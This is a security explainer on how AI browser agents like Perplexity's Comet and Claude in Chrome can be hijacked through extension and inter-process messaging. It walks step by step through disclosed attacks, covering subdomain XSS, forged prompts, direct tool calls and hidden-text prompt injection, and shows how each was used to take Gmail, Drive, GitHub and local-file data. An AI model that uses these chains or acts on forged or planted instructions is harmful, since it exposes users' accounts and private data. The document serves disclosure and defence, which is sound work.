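# How AI browser agents can leak user data through extension and inter-process messaging

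## How browser extensions exchange messages, and what an AI agent adds

An agentic browser lets an AI model navigate, read pages and act for the user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with an agent built in, while Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that adds one to an existing browser. The user can ask the agent to summarize the morning's mail or add a meeting to the calendar, and it does this in the user's own browser, on sites where the user is already signed in.

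The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, while the code that clicks, scrolls and reads runs on the user's computer. To exchange commands and results between the two, vendors mostly reused channels that browser makers had built for other purposes. These channels connect web pages to extensions, the browser's own processes to each other, and the browser to programs on the computer. If the receiving code misidentifies the sender, an outsider can use the agent's access to steal mail, files, credentials or browsing history.

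### Origins, and why one site cannot read another

Browsers keep sites apart by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. A page loaded from example.com over http cannot access a page loaded from the same host over https, because the scheme and port differ. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* notes that there is no single policy, since the details vary between browser functions, but the purpose is always to let people visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering with their sessions on other sites. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy* gives the textbook example of a malicious page in one tab and Gmail in another. Without the policy, the malicious page could read the user's email or send email in the user's name.

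Chrome, Edge, Brave, Comet and Atlas all build on Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, so they share a basic architecture. Web pages run in sandboxed renderer processes with few privileges. A single browser process has much broader privileges, and the Chromium project compares it to an operating system's kernel. On desktop computers, Chromium also aims to give each site separate processes. A site can include several origins, such as two subdomains of the same domain.

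The same-origin policy separates origins from each other, but not scripts within one origin. A page's own code, an advertising script it loads and a script injected by an attacker all run with the same rights. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run as if it belonged to another site, typically because the site inserts user input into a page without neutralising it. In an ordinary browser, the damage is mostly limited to the vulnerable site. Yashar and Shelev, in *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, a 2026 survey for the security vendor Varonis, argue that in an agentic browser the same flaw can give an attacker access to the rest of the browsing session. Whether it does depends on which messages the vulnerable site is allowed to send to the agent and how those messages travel.

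### The parts of an extension

An extension is a package of code that the user adds to the browser. Its manifest file declares the permissions it requests, the pages it runs in and the outside senders that may message it. Its service worker runs in the background, holds the extension's privileges and receives the messages. Its content scripts run inside web pages, where they read and change the content.

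This division dates back to at least 2009, when the Chromium Blog described extensions as running in a separate operating-system process from web pages and the browser's core. Content scripts were an exception and shared the page's process, because they need to work closely with the page. To keep the two from interfering, Chrome runs the content script in an "isolated world", a separate JavaScript environment. According to Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*, the page and the content script share the document tree (the DOM) but cannot access each other's variables. An extension can also run a script in the page's own environment, called the main world, by setting one field in its manifest.

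According to Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ*, the isolated world gives an extension some protection from the page but does not protect the page from the extension. An extension that has access to a site can run code in that site's main world at any time. Chromium does not count this as a bug, since such an extension can already read and change everything on the site. This creates a problem for agents, because code that an extension puts into the main world looks from outside like the site's own code.

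The extension's protection from the page is also limited. A page that exploits a bug in the renderer can take over the whole process, including the content script. Anforowicz, writing to extension developers for Chrome's Site Isolation team, told them to treat content scripts as possibly under the page's control, to send them no secrets, and never to let their messages trigger a fetch of an arbitrary address or pass arbitrary arguments to an extension's functions. That advice was sound for a password manager or a note-taking tool, but an agent's extension has to open whatever page the task requires and act on it. Its developers therefore cannot restrict the commands nearly as much, and must rely more on knowing who sent them.

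### The channels, and what each receiver learns about the sender

The simplest channel is `window.postMessage`, a standard web function that sends data from one window or frame to another. The receiver also gets the sender's origin, which Chrome protects from forgery even by a renderer process that an attacker controls, according to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*. But the receiving code has to check that origin against a list of approved senders, because the browser does not. If the developer forgot the check, the code accepts messages from any origin.

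Pages also use `postMessage` to reach extensions indirectly. The page posts a message to its own window, where a content script receives it and relays it to the service worker. Google's sample code for this relay checks that the message came from the same window, which blocks messages from other frames but accepts them from any script in the page. The service worker then receives a message from the extension's own content script.

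For messages inside an extension, Chrome provides `runtime.sendMessage`, which carries one message and an optional reply, and `runtime.connect`, which opens a lasting connection called a port. Both give the receiver a record of the sender. Chrome for Developers' *browser.runtime* lists the sending extension's ID if there is one, the origin and address of the page or frame, the tab, the frame and document identifiers, and the name of the local program if a program opened the connection. Chrome protects the ID, origin and address against forgery, but no field identifies the script that sent the message. Even an accurate record doesn't show that the message's content is trustworthy, and Chrome for Developers' *Message passing* tells developers to assume that an attacker may have composed any message from a content script.

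Messages from outside the extension arrive at separate listeners, `onMessageExternal` and `onConnectExternal`, so that the developer can treat them differently. The manifest setting `externally_connectable` controls who may use them, through a list of extension IDs and a list of URL patterns for web pages. The defaults are easy to get wrong. According to Chrome for Developers, an extension without this setting accepts connections from every other extension but from no web page. If the setting is present but leaves out the list of IDs, no other extension can connect. A URL pattern may cover every subdomain of a domain, which later mattered a good deal for Comet and perplexity.ai. Google's documentation is inconsistent about the pattern that matches all URLs. The setting's reference page lists it as invalid, while the general messaging guide presents it as a way to allow every domain.

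An extension cannot send the first message to a web page over this channel, but it can reply to the page's messages, and the reply is what matters to an attacker seeking data.

Native messaging connects an extension to a program installed on the computer. The program registers itself with a small file that gives its location and the IDs of the extensions that may call it. Chrome for Developers' *Native messaging* rules out wildcards in that list. The extension needs a separate permission, and content scripts cannot use the channel. When a permitted extension calls, Chrome starts the program as a separate process, passes it the extension's ID as the first argument, and exchanges messages through the program's standard input and output. The ID identifies the calling extension but not who asked it to call. If a web page sends a message to an extension and the extension forwards it to a program,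 each receiver can check only its immediate sender, so the program cannot identify the page unless the extension's developer passes that information on.

Most of this is built on Mojo, the system that Chromium's processes use to send messages to one another. A Mojo pipe has two ends, and an interface defines which messages may pass through it. According to Chromium's *Intro to Mojo & Services*, a page's frame gets an interface by asking a broker in the browser process, which provides only the interfaces that the browser's developers have registered for that kind of frame. The browser treats a request for any other interface as misbehaviour and may shut down the renderer. The receiver of a message knows which process and frame hold the other end of the pipe, and can look up the frame's origin in the browser's own records. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* makes the more privileged process responsible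 for checking any other claim in the message. Chromium's *Security rules* say that the browser process should not handle messages from web content at all. Some agentic browsers nonetheless let their vendor's web pages send commands to this layer.

### One message from page to extension

Suppose a script on an AI vendor's website requests the text of another tab from the agent's extension. The request passes through five stages.

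1. The script calls `runtime.sendMessage` and names the extension by its ID. On most sites this would fail at once, because the function is not there. In Comet, Yashar and Shelev found it on sites that the extension's manifest lists, while on an ordinary site such as google.com it was undefined.

2. The renderer process cannot reach the extension directly. It sends the message to the browser process over Mojo, together with a statement of what kind of sender this is (a web page, a content script, another extension) and of the page's address.

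3. The browser process tests that statement against its own records. In the code that Chromium (2023) publishes for this step, a process that claims to speak for an extension must be one that may host that extension. A process that claims to speak for a content script must be one in which that extension has run such a script. A sender that claims to be a web page must carry no extension ID. If the claim fails, the browser process discards the message and records the renderer as misbehaving.

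4. The browser process looks up the target and, since this sender is an outsider, consults `externally_connectable`. The channel-opening code, from Chromium (2012), compares another extension's ID with the list of IDs, and compares a web page's address with the list of patterns. It uses the address that the browser process itself recorded when the page loaded, so a page cannot lie about where it came from. A refused sender gets the same error as if the extension did not exist, which keeps websites from using refusals to find out what the user has installed.

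5. The browser wakes the service worker if it is asleep and delivers the message, with the sender record, to the external listener. From here on the extension's own code decides what to do. Any reply travels back to the script that called.

Yashar and Shelev describe the fourth stage as a comparison of origins, but the code matches the frame's full address. A frame's origin may not match its address, for instance if the frame is blank or sandboxed. Under Chromium's rules, its developers should prefer the origin for security decisions. The listener receives both the origin and the address, and can repeat the check more strictly.

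These checks are good, but they can't distinguish between scripts running in the same page. Three different scripts could have made the call in the first stage: the vendor's own code, a script injected through an XSS flaw on the vendor's site, or a script that another extension placed in the page's main world. The service worker would receive the same record from each. The third case also bypasses the list of extension IDs, since a web-page sender never has one. An agent's extension may therefore block messages from all other extensions in its manifest and still receive commands from one of them, if that extension has access to a page the manifest allows.

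### What it takes to read each kind of data

A message is useful to its sender only if the receiver can do something the sender cannot. For agents, the most important such ability often comes from the `debugger` permission, which gives an extension access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface behind the browser's developer tools. The extension can then operate any website, including in ways that normally require a person at the keyboard. Chromium's FAQ adds that the permission can in some cases bypass other limits, such as the list of sites an extension may touch or the setting that controls access to local files. It should not allow an extension to change the browser's settings, install other extensions or run a program outside the sandbox. Comet's agent extension uses this permission to click and scroll.

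A site stores cookies in the browser to recognise a signed-in user, and the browser sends them with later requests. The site can mark a cookie HttpOnly so that scripts can't read it, and Chrome then keeps it out of the page's process.

| Data | What is enough to read it | What normally stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a page | A script in the page's origin, or an extension with access to the site | The same-origin policy, for other sites |
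| Cookies without HttpOnly | A script in the site's origin, including one that arrived by XSS | Chrome withholds them from the processes of other sites |
| Cookies with HttpOnly | Access at the level of the developer tools, which `debugger` can give | Chrome keeps them out of page processes, even the site's own |
| Browsing history | An extension with the `history` permission | Websites have no such permission |
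| Typed passwords | A script in the login page, or an extension with access to that page | The same-origin policy, for other sites |
| Saved passwords | As for typed ones, once the browser has filled them into the form | The browser process releases them only to the site they belong to |
| Local files | An extension for which the user has switched on file access; in some cases `debugger`; a local program | Ordinary web pages should have no access |

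An agent makes these rows less distinct, because an attacker who can steer it does not need the cookie. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits points out that agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests. HttpOnly still works and the cookie stays in the browser, but the agent can open the mailbox that the cookie unlocks and read the mail as page text. The first row of the table therefore includes whatever the user can see on any site where they are logged in.

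### Direct tool calls, forged prompts and hidden text

An attacker can set an agent to work in three ways that differ in how much the AI model has to do with it.

A direct tool call is a message that makes the agent's software act without the model deciding anything. Comet has a group of simple tools, such as one that fetches a page's content and one that navigates to an address, and the extension runs them when it receives a suitable message. When Yashar and Shelev asked Microsoft's Edge Copilot in the chat to open google.com, it replied that it could not navigate directly. They then sent a message from the context of Copilot's own web page, and the browser opened the site. Training the model to be more careful would not have prevented this, because the message reached the tool without going through the model.

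A forged prompt is an instruction that arrives over a message channel and that the agent mistakes for the user's own. When a separate tool starts Comet's agent, the extension connects to Perplexity's server, which sends back individual clicks, scrolls and pauses until the task is done. The model takes part in handling a forged prompt, so it may decline the request, or the product may stop to ask the user for approval. These safeguards may work, but they rest on the false premise that the user wants the task done. Perplexity had foreseen one version of the problem, in which a link to its site carries a question in the address. Comet switches off the agent's tools when a prompt arrives that way, and Yashar and Shelev could not trigger the tools when they tried this route.

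An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page, document or chat message for the agent to read during a legitimate task, without sending any message to the agent's software. This is indirect prompt injection, and it works because language models do not reliably distinguish the material they are reading from the instructions they are following. Trail of Bits planted such text in a shared code snippet, a PDF and an Instagram direct message. In one test, the agent fetched personal data from a service where the user was signed in and sent it out in a web request. The firm did not name the products because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. It compares the attack to XSS and to cross-site request forgery, in which one site causes the browser to send another site a request that carries the user's cookies.

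A vendor can block a direct tool call by checking the sender properly or by removing the tool from the external listener. The sender check also blocks forged prompts. It doesn't protect against hidden text, because the agent fetches that text itself and every sender is genuine.

Direct tool calls and forged prompts are both examples of what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate power for someone who lacks that power. Here, the extension has permission to read every tab, and a script without that permission can exploit it by sending the extension a message. The extension doesn't have to malfunction for this to work, and the exchange looks like normal use to the browser.

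### Three attackers, and what each one gains

A malicious website starts with control of little more than its own origin. It can post messages to windows and frames that it can address, and to any content script that listens on its pages, but it can use an extension's external listener only if the extension's manifest lists the site. Otherwise, it needs either a relay that forwards messages without proper checks or a way to run code on a listed site. XSS is the usual way to do the latter, though Yashar and Shelev also mention taking over an abandoned subdomain or interfering with DNS lookups.

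A co-installed extension is another extension in the same browser that tries to use the agent's privileges. It may be malicious from the start or compromised later, and it starts with only its own permissions. It can message the agent's extension under its own ID if the agent's manifest has no `externally_connectable` setting or allows all extension IDs. Otherwise, it can send messages from the main world of a page listed in that setting, provided it has access to the page.

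Chromium's threat model excludes local programs running under the user's account, along with physically local attacks in general. According to Chromium's FAQ, native messaging is not a secure channel, other programs on the machine can start a native messaging host and communicate with it, and an extension from outside Google's store can use any ID. Developers who need more protection have to add their own.

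Attackers start with different access, so the severity of a flaw depends on what a message lets the sender reach that it could not reach before. A script on a news site gains nothing if it gets an agent to return the text of the news page, but if it gets the user's mail, it has crossed the boundary that the same-origin policy enforces. A co-installed extension with permission to read every site gains little from an agent that reads mail for it, though it might gain access to local files. The same message from an extension with access to a single site would be a serious escalation, so judging a demonstration requires checking the attacking extension's manifest, which declares its permissions.

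The test is hardest to apply to local programs. A program running under the user's account can usually open the user's documents without a browser, so an agent that reads files for it adds almost nothing. The program might also be able to access a signed-in bank session open in the running browser without the agent, but the effort required depends on the operating system. How much the agent adds then depends on how much of that effort it saves.

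## Comet and the open perplexity.ai subdomains

In August 2025, a script on a minor Perplexity website could read the Gmail inbox of a signed-in Comet user who opened a link to that site. The security firm Hacktron found the flaw, and Perplexity patched it within a day. Pedhapati and sudi published the details that November in *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*. UXSS stands for universal cross-site scripting, a flaw in a browser or extension that gives an attacker's script the effect of XSS on every site. The article advertises Hacktron's AI tools for finding such flaws, but it also prints the relevant parts of Comet's manifest and code.

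The attack needed two mistakes, either of which would have done little damage alone. Comet's extension accepted messages from every subdomain of perplexity.ai, and one of those subdomains had an XSS flaw.

### Why the extension takes commands from a website

Comet comes with three extensions that Perplexity wrote. According to *Perplexity Comet*, a reverse-engineering study by Zenity Labs, another security vendor, the first reads pages and carries out clicks. The second manages tabs and the side panel, and gives Perplexity's web application access to the browsing history, the most visited sites and the content of tabs. The third has no permissions and only holds files for the interface. Yashar and Shelev instead describe the third extension as an analytics component that monitors the agent, so the two teams may have examined different versions.

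Comet force-installs these extensions without asking the user to approve the `debugger` permission, and the user cannot remove or disable them on the browser's extensions page. The extensions are not in Google's store, so their updates come from Perplexity's own server. Perplexity can send out a fix without waiting for users to install it.

The side panel where the user types is an ordinary web page on www.perplexity.ai. When the user submits a request, Perplexity's server streams the model's answer to this page. If the task requires the browser, the server adds a task description to the stream, and the page forwards it to the agent extension through Chrome's messaging system. Comet therefore works only if at least one Perplexity page can command the extension.

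The manifest's `externally_connectable` setting had a wildcard in place of the subdomain, so any forum, event page or trial project that Perplexity hosted on a perplexity.ai subdomain could also message the extension. The side panel and Comet's start page are both on www.perplexity.ai, and Zenity's description suggests that allowing this one host would have been enough. Chrome accepts such a pattern without warning. The Chrome for Developers documentation rules out only broader ones, such as a wildcard covering every site under a top-level domain.

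### The logout page

Pedhapati saw the wildcard in the manifest and asked the team to look for XSS on any perplexity.ai subdomain. They listed the subdomains, ran Hacktron's tool on one that used the forum software Discourse, and scanned the JavaScript of several others. Before the tool finished, sudi found a flaw by hand on the logout page of the "fellowship" subdomain.

The link to that page included the address where the user should go after logging out. The page opened this address without checking that it was a web address, so an attacker could put a script there instead, and the browser would run it as the site's own. A filter from the network company Cloudflare blocked the obvious attempts, but another Hacktron researcher found a form of script that it let through. The usual fix for this kind of flaw is to accept return addresses only from a fixed list, which doesn't depend on a filter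 detecting every script.

In Comet, the injected script could send messages to the agent extension as well as control the page. The browser process allowed the messages because the script was running on a perplexity.ai page. In another browser, the attacker would have gained control only of a page on a site that few people use.

### What the extension did with the messages

The extension's external listeners accepted some harmless commands, such as closing the side panel, but also three kinds that gave an attacker real power.

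One was a test function, apparently left over from development. It accepted any web address from the sender and used the `debugger` permission to return a snapshot of the page, including its full HTML and accessibility tree, the description that browsers prepare for screen readers. Pedhapati and sudi report that the function also accepted local file addresses, so it could return documents from the user's disk.

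The second group, the simple tools, could open, close and group tabs, return a page's content, take a screenshot of the visible tab, and search the open tabs and browsing history. Perplexity's assistant needs them for everyday tasks, such as answering a question about an open article or finding a page the user visited last week. An injected script could use them to open Gmail and receive the text of the inbox in the reply.

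Messages to the test function and the simple tools were direct tool calls. No language model processed them, so training a model to refuse such requests could not have blocked them.

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an earlier audit, whose published findings all concern prompt injection. In tests in April 2025, before Comet's launch, text planted on web pages led the agent to send Gmail messages to an attacker's server. One of these attacks depended on accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the model identified the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A vendor can train a model to reject such text more often, but that training would not fix a function that returns a snapshot on request. The audit's threat model divides Comet into the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, while the flaw Hacktron found lay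 between a web page and an extension that both ran on the user's computer.

The third kind of command started the agent on a task written in ordinary language, so an attacker could use it to forge a prompt. The model could in principle have refused the task. If it didn't, an unsuspecting user would probably have had to notice the activity on the screen and stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents and their safety features, found that Comet runs on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations.

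### What Hacktron demonstrated, and where it failed

Hacktron's video shows the attack reading Gmail content and changing the user's name on Perplexity. Reading Gmail is more serious because a script on a perplexity.ai page should not be able to read anything from Google. The name change shows that the attacker could also alter an account, though this account was with Perplexity, whose site the attacker had already entered.

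The evidence for local files is weaker. According to the article, the test function accepted file addresses, but the screenshot shows a snapshot of google.com. The claim is still plausible because Yashar and Shelev later read a local file with one of the simple tools.

The team also tried and failed to run its own program on the user's computer. It could open the browser's internal downloads page, where it hoped to launch a downloaded file with a click. It also opened Chrome's extension store to install a malicious extension with high privileges. The agent clicked the install button but apparently could not click the confirmation prompt that followed. That prompt is part of the browser rather than the web page, so control over every page was not enough to answer it. Comet had another interface that could run commands on the computer. Other researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Security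 gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, found that it was also open to perplexity.ai subdomains.

### The patch and the wildcard

Hacktron reported the flaw on August 19, 2025. Perplexity released a patch the next day, and Hacktron confirmed on August 21 that the patch worked. Perplexity paid a $6,000 bounty. Pedhapati and sudi praise the company's security lead, Kyle Polley, for the quick response, but they do not say what the patch changed.

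The possible repairs differ in how much they prevent. Fixing the logout page would block this attack but leave the extension exposed to the next XSS flaw on any other subdomain. Removing the test function from the external listener would remove one way to read pages and files, but the simple tools would remain. Listing only one host in the manifest would cut off all the neglected subdomains.

A made-up example gives an idea of how much a wildcard can add to the risk. Suppose a company has 50 subdomains, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an XSS flaw. The chance that all 50 are free of such flaws is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61%. The chance of at least one flaw is therefore:

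1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The risk is 1% for an extension that trusts one of these hosts and about 39% for one that trusts them all. These numbers are illustrative and do not indicate how many subdomains Perplexity has or how well it maintains them.

Flaws in real subdomains are not independent, and some subdomains are more secure than others. If many of them use the same code, their flaws tend to occur together, which makes the chance of at least one flaw lower than the formula gives. But a company usually tests its main product more thoroughly than a small side project. If one of the 50 sites has a 10% chance of a flaw and the other 49 stay at 1%, the chance of at least one flaw rises to about 45%. The attacker can also choose which sites to search and needs to find only one flaw. Pedhapati writes that he was "100% sure" of finding an XSS flaw somewhere.

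Narrowing the list to one host does not protect against a flaw on that host, or stop another installed extension with access to its pages from posing as Perplexity's own code. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* reported that researchers had hijacked Comet's assistant from another extension. To limit the damage in such cases, the listener has to offer less. For example, it could return content only from tabs that the user has shared with the assistant.

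### Why the protection against malicious links does not help

Comet turns off a flag called `local_search_enabled` when a prompt arrives in a link or the user comes from an outside site. The assistant can then still answer, but it cannot navigate or use the browser tools. This restriction guards against the danger of prompts in links, which Yashar and Shelev call "agentic CSRF", after cross-site request forgery. The flag stays on for prompts from places that Comet trusts, such as the address bar and Perplexity's official onboarding pages.

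This safeguard checks how a prompt arrived. A direct tool call contains no prompt, so there is nothing to check. The injected script in Hacktron's attack called the tools this way, without going through Perplexity's search page. A message that starts the agent does contain a task, but it comes from a page that the extension already trusts. Yashar and Shelev do not report testing the flag against such a message, though nothing in their description suggests that it would apply. Defences against cross-site request forgery on ordinary websites have the same limitation, and generally fail once an attacker's script is running inside the site.

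Links may also expose data that the browser tools do not handle. On August 27, 2025, a week after the patch for Hacktron's flaw, the browser-security vendor LayerX reported to Perplexity that a crafted link could make Comet's assistant search its memory of earlier tasks and the user's connected services, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, and send the results to an attacker. LayerX says it demonstrated the attack on both email and calendar invitations. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". LayerX does not mention the flag, so it is unclear whether Comet already had it. Even if it did, a switch for the browser tools would not necessarily block access to memory and connected accounts.

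### Varonis's tests in 2026

Perplexity's patch left the channel in place. In a study published for Varonis in April 2026, Yashar and Shelev found that Perplexity's site still sent tool commands to the agent extension in the same way. They had no new XSS flaw on a trusted domain, so their tests simulated what an attacker could do after finding one.

In the most important test, the researchers used the agent extension's content-reading tool to read a file on the computer's own disk. They then asked Perplexity's chat to do the same, and it also returned the file. A user asking for their own file is not an attack, but the model did not refuse the request, and a forged prompt could ask for the same thing. The researchers also tried to reach the local router's address from the chat, which might open a way into a home or office network. They label this an attempt and do not report the result.

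These results are hard to square with Zenity's description of the extension, which includes fixed blocks that the model cannot override. The blocked addresses include:

- internal browser pages, such as the settings and the password manager
- files on the user's disk
- sites that Perplexity or the user has put on a blocklist

Zenity found these checks in the function that handles commands from Perplexity's server during an agent task. The content-reading tool does not need the agent, so its requests may have bypassed the checks. Alternatively, Perplexity may have added the file check after Varonis ran its tests, or the versions may have differed in some other way. If the requests did bypass the checks, the fix is to apply the same check to every function that can open an address, however the command arrives.

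The content-reading tool also poses a risk because it loads the whole page in a hidden tab and runs any scripts the page contains, so that it can capture text the scripts generate. Yashar and Shelev warn that an attacker could publish a page on an invented subject. If a user asked about that subject, the agent would open the attacker's page because no other source exists, and the page could then start a download. The download prompt they show comes from GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code, which loads pages in a similar way, so it doesn't demonstrate the attack on Comet itself. They did steer Perplexity's assistant to another site with an instruction hidden in a page's title, but an update fixed that during their research.

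### Browsing history without an attacker

A lawsuit from November 2026 concerns messages between Comet's extensions. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that the central question is whether the browser's history-access setting works. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), two Californian users allege that one extension monitors the active tab and passes each new address, including any search terms in it, to a second extension, which sends it to Perplexity along with identifiers for the device and the visitor. They say this happens even after the user turns the setting off and before the user has opened the assistant.

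The plaintiffs raise a possible harmless purpose, preparing suggested questions for the side panel, but argue that a closed panel has no use for them. Perplexity had not answered the complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it. The complaint contains no independent test results and does not identify the versions of Comet it describes. Zenity's study lends the account some support, since it found that the second extension supplies history and tab content to Perplexity's web application for "contextual suggestions". However, the study does not show that addresses leave the computer when the setting is off.

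If the allegation is true, the extension would have to check the user's setting before it sends an address. Stricter sender checks would not help, because both extensions are genuine and the recipient is the vendor.

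## Claude in Chrome and its trust in claude.ai

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome had the same kind of wildcard as Comet. In December 2025, four months after Perplexity's patch, the security firm Koi reported that the extension took instructions from every subdomain of claude.ai, the site of Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic limited this to a single origin in January 2026. In April, LayerX sent instructions to the extension from a script inside that origin, and in May another firm, Manifold Security, found a route that did not depend on the list of approved senders.

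The extension, which many reports call Claude for Chrome, adds a side panel where the user types a task for Claude to carry out in the user's own tabs. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* points out that the agent is signed in wherever the user is, and that no setting prevents this. The agent can read a page as an accessibility tree, plain text or a screenshot. It can also run JavaScript in pages, according to Koi, which put the number of users above three million.

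Unlike Comet's side panel, Claude's is part of the extension, and web pages cannot read it or click in it. Anthropic therefore had less need for a channel from its website to the agent, but it built one to introduce new users to the product.

### An onboarding feature open to every subdomain

Koi traced the flaw, which it named ShadowPrompt, to a message handler meant for an onboarding demonstration. The handler accepted prompts from any page on any claude.ai subdomain and passed them to Claude, which treated them as if the user had typed them. It did not allow direct tool calls, as Comet had, but a forged prompt could ask Claude to do anything.

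To use the handler, Koi needed a subdomain where it could run its own script. Anthropic gets its CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, from a company called Arkose Labs, which hosts the puzzle components on a subdomain of claude.ai. The supplier's code therefore had the same right to message the extension as Anthropic's own pages. Koi found no way into the current version of the component. But Arkose had left an older version online, and that one had an XSS flaw. The attack had five steps:

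1. The victim opens the attacker's page, which loads the old CAPTCHA component in an invisible frame.
2. The page posts a message to the frame. The component should check the sender's origin, but it accepts messages from any site.
3. The message replaces some of the text that the puzzle displays. The component inserts this text into its page as HTML without cleaning it, so a script hidden in the text runs.
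4. The script now belongs to a claude.ai subdomain, and Chrome lets it message the extension.
5. The extension hands the script's prompt to Claude as a request from the user.

The same-origin policy did not prevent this, because it lets a page load another site's frame and post messages to it. Chrome's sender check did not help either, because it covers the frame's address and not the page that contains the frame. A site can block other sites from embedding it, but a CAPTCHA component has to be embedded to work, so its owner can at most restrict which sites may embed it.

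### The stolen Google token and the two repairs

Koi's video shows a malicious website using this chain to steal a Google access token, a string that Google's services accept as proof that the user has signed in. According to Koi, the token gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. The thief no longer needs the agent and can use the token from another computer after the victim has closed the browser.

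Koi also lists exporting the user's chatbot conversations and sending email in the user's name, but as possibilities rather than separate demonstrations. The theft in the video happens in the active tab, where an attentive user could have noticed it, but Koi says a real attacker could have worked in background tabs. Koi also says the victim sees no permission prompt, but does not state which approval mode the extension was in.

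Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepts these messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai. Koi tested it three days later and found that it rejected the attack. Anthropic closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later, because the flaw in the CAPTCHA component still endangered anyone with an older version of the extension.

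Koi notified Arkose on February 3, which was 39 days after it notified Anthropic. Arkose confirmed the flaw within a day and blocked the vulnerable address on February 19. In its final test on February 24, Koi found that both problems were gone. Koi advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later.

Arkose's fix protected even users with an outdated extension, but only against this one flaw. Anthropic's fix required users to update the extension, but it also protected against future XSS flaws on any subdomain. Neither fix changed the handler, which still accepted any prompt from a script on claude.ai.

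### Extensions that type into a chatbot

By then LayerX had shown that such a script could come from a source other than Anthropic. *ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to ‘Man in the Prompt’ Browser Attack* (Eshed, 2025) presented this work in July 2025. A chatbot's prompt box is an ordinary part of the web page, so an extension with access to the page can read the user's prompts or write its own. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek as vulnerable.

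In the ChatGPT demonstration, an extension opened the chatbot in a background tab, asked it for information, sent the answer to an outside server and deleted the conversation. The Gemini demonstration went further because Gemini can connect to a company's Google Workspace account. The extension could request emails, contacts, files and meeting summaries by writing prompts on Gemini's page.

Google replied that this was not a software vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. LayerX agreed that it did not need a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Google's answer fits Chromium's general position that an extension with access to a site may do anything the user can do there. Nine months later, LayerX applied the same idea to a chatbot site that could command a browser agent.

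### ClaudeBleed

On April 27, 2026, LayerX reported a flaw, which it called ClaudeBleed, in version 1.0.69 of Claude in Chrome. Its researchers wrote a small extension that ran a script in the main world of claude.ai. The script sent a prompt to the same onboarding handler that Koi had used. Because the message came from https://claude.ai, it passed the exact-origin check from January. LayerX describes its extension as having no permissions, though the manifest still had to list claude.ai as a site where the script would run.

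LayerX reports four results:

- Claude took a file from the user's Google Drive and shared it with an outsider.
- Claude summarised the five most recent emails in the inbox, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.
- Claude sent an email that the remote attacker had dictated.
- Claude took source code from a private repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service.

The attacking script could not see into the side panel, so the researchers judged success by the effects, such as an email arriving or a file becoming shared. In the Gmail and Drive tests, Claude itself delivered the data using the services' normal functions, so an administrator looking at the logs would see a user sending an email or sharing a document.

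SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* and CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* relied on LayerX's account and did not repeat the tests. Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, but it had already in effect accepted that the flaw was real. On April 28 it told LayerX that the submission duplicated an earlier report and that it had merged a fix that would remove the message handler.

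### Why LayerX called version 1.0.70 a partial fix

The next version, 1.0.70, came out on May 6. LayerX found that it still contained the handler, but Anthropic had added an approval step in the side panel for actions such as opening a site, operating a page or summarising its content. A co-installed extension could still send a prompt, but Claude was supposed to ask the user before acting on it.

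LayerX objected that this change did not establish who had sent the prompt. Claude in Chrome also had a mode called "Act without asking", for users who did not want to approve every action. In that mode, the new approval prompts did not appear and the original attack still worked. LayerX also reports that an attack could get past the approval prompts in the default mode. Its video shows the test extension directing version 1.0.70 to open a Drive file named "Top Secret" and share it with someone outside.

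LayerX proposed that Anthropic tie each approval to one action, have the page sign its messages, and list trusted extension IDs instead of websites in the manifest. Signing would help only if the page could keep its key from other scripts running in it. Listing only extension IDs would cut claude.ai off from the handler, because a web page has no extension ID. That would have blocked both ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed, and Anthropic would have lost little if the handler served only the onboarding demonstration.

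### Whether the attacker already had this access

Someone who accepts Google's 2025 reasoning could dismiss ClaudeBleed in the same way. The user chose to install the attacking extension and let it run on claude.ai, where it can already read every conversation, type into the prompt box and press the buttons. It is therefore hard to see what more harm the extension could do by messaging Claude in Chrome.

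This is correct for the data on claude.ai, because no change to Claude in Chrome could hide a user's chats from an extension that has permission to read the page that displays them. It is also mostly correct for an extension that can already read every website.

LayerX's extension needed access only to claude.ai, but it obtained data from Gmail, Drive and GitHub through Claude in Chrome. A user who lets an extension read and change data on claude.ai has not agreed to give it access to their email or code repositories. ClaudeBleed is therefore a flaw in the agent, not just a consequence of installing a bad extension.

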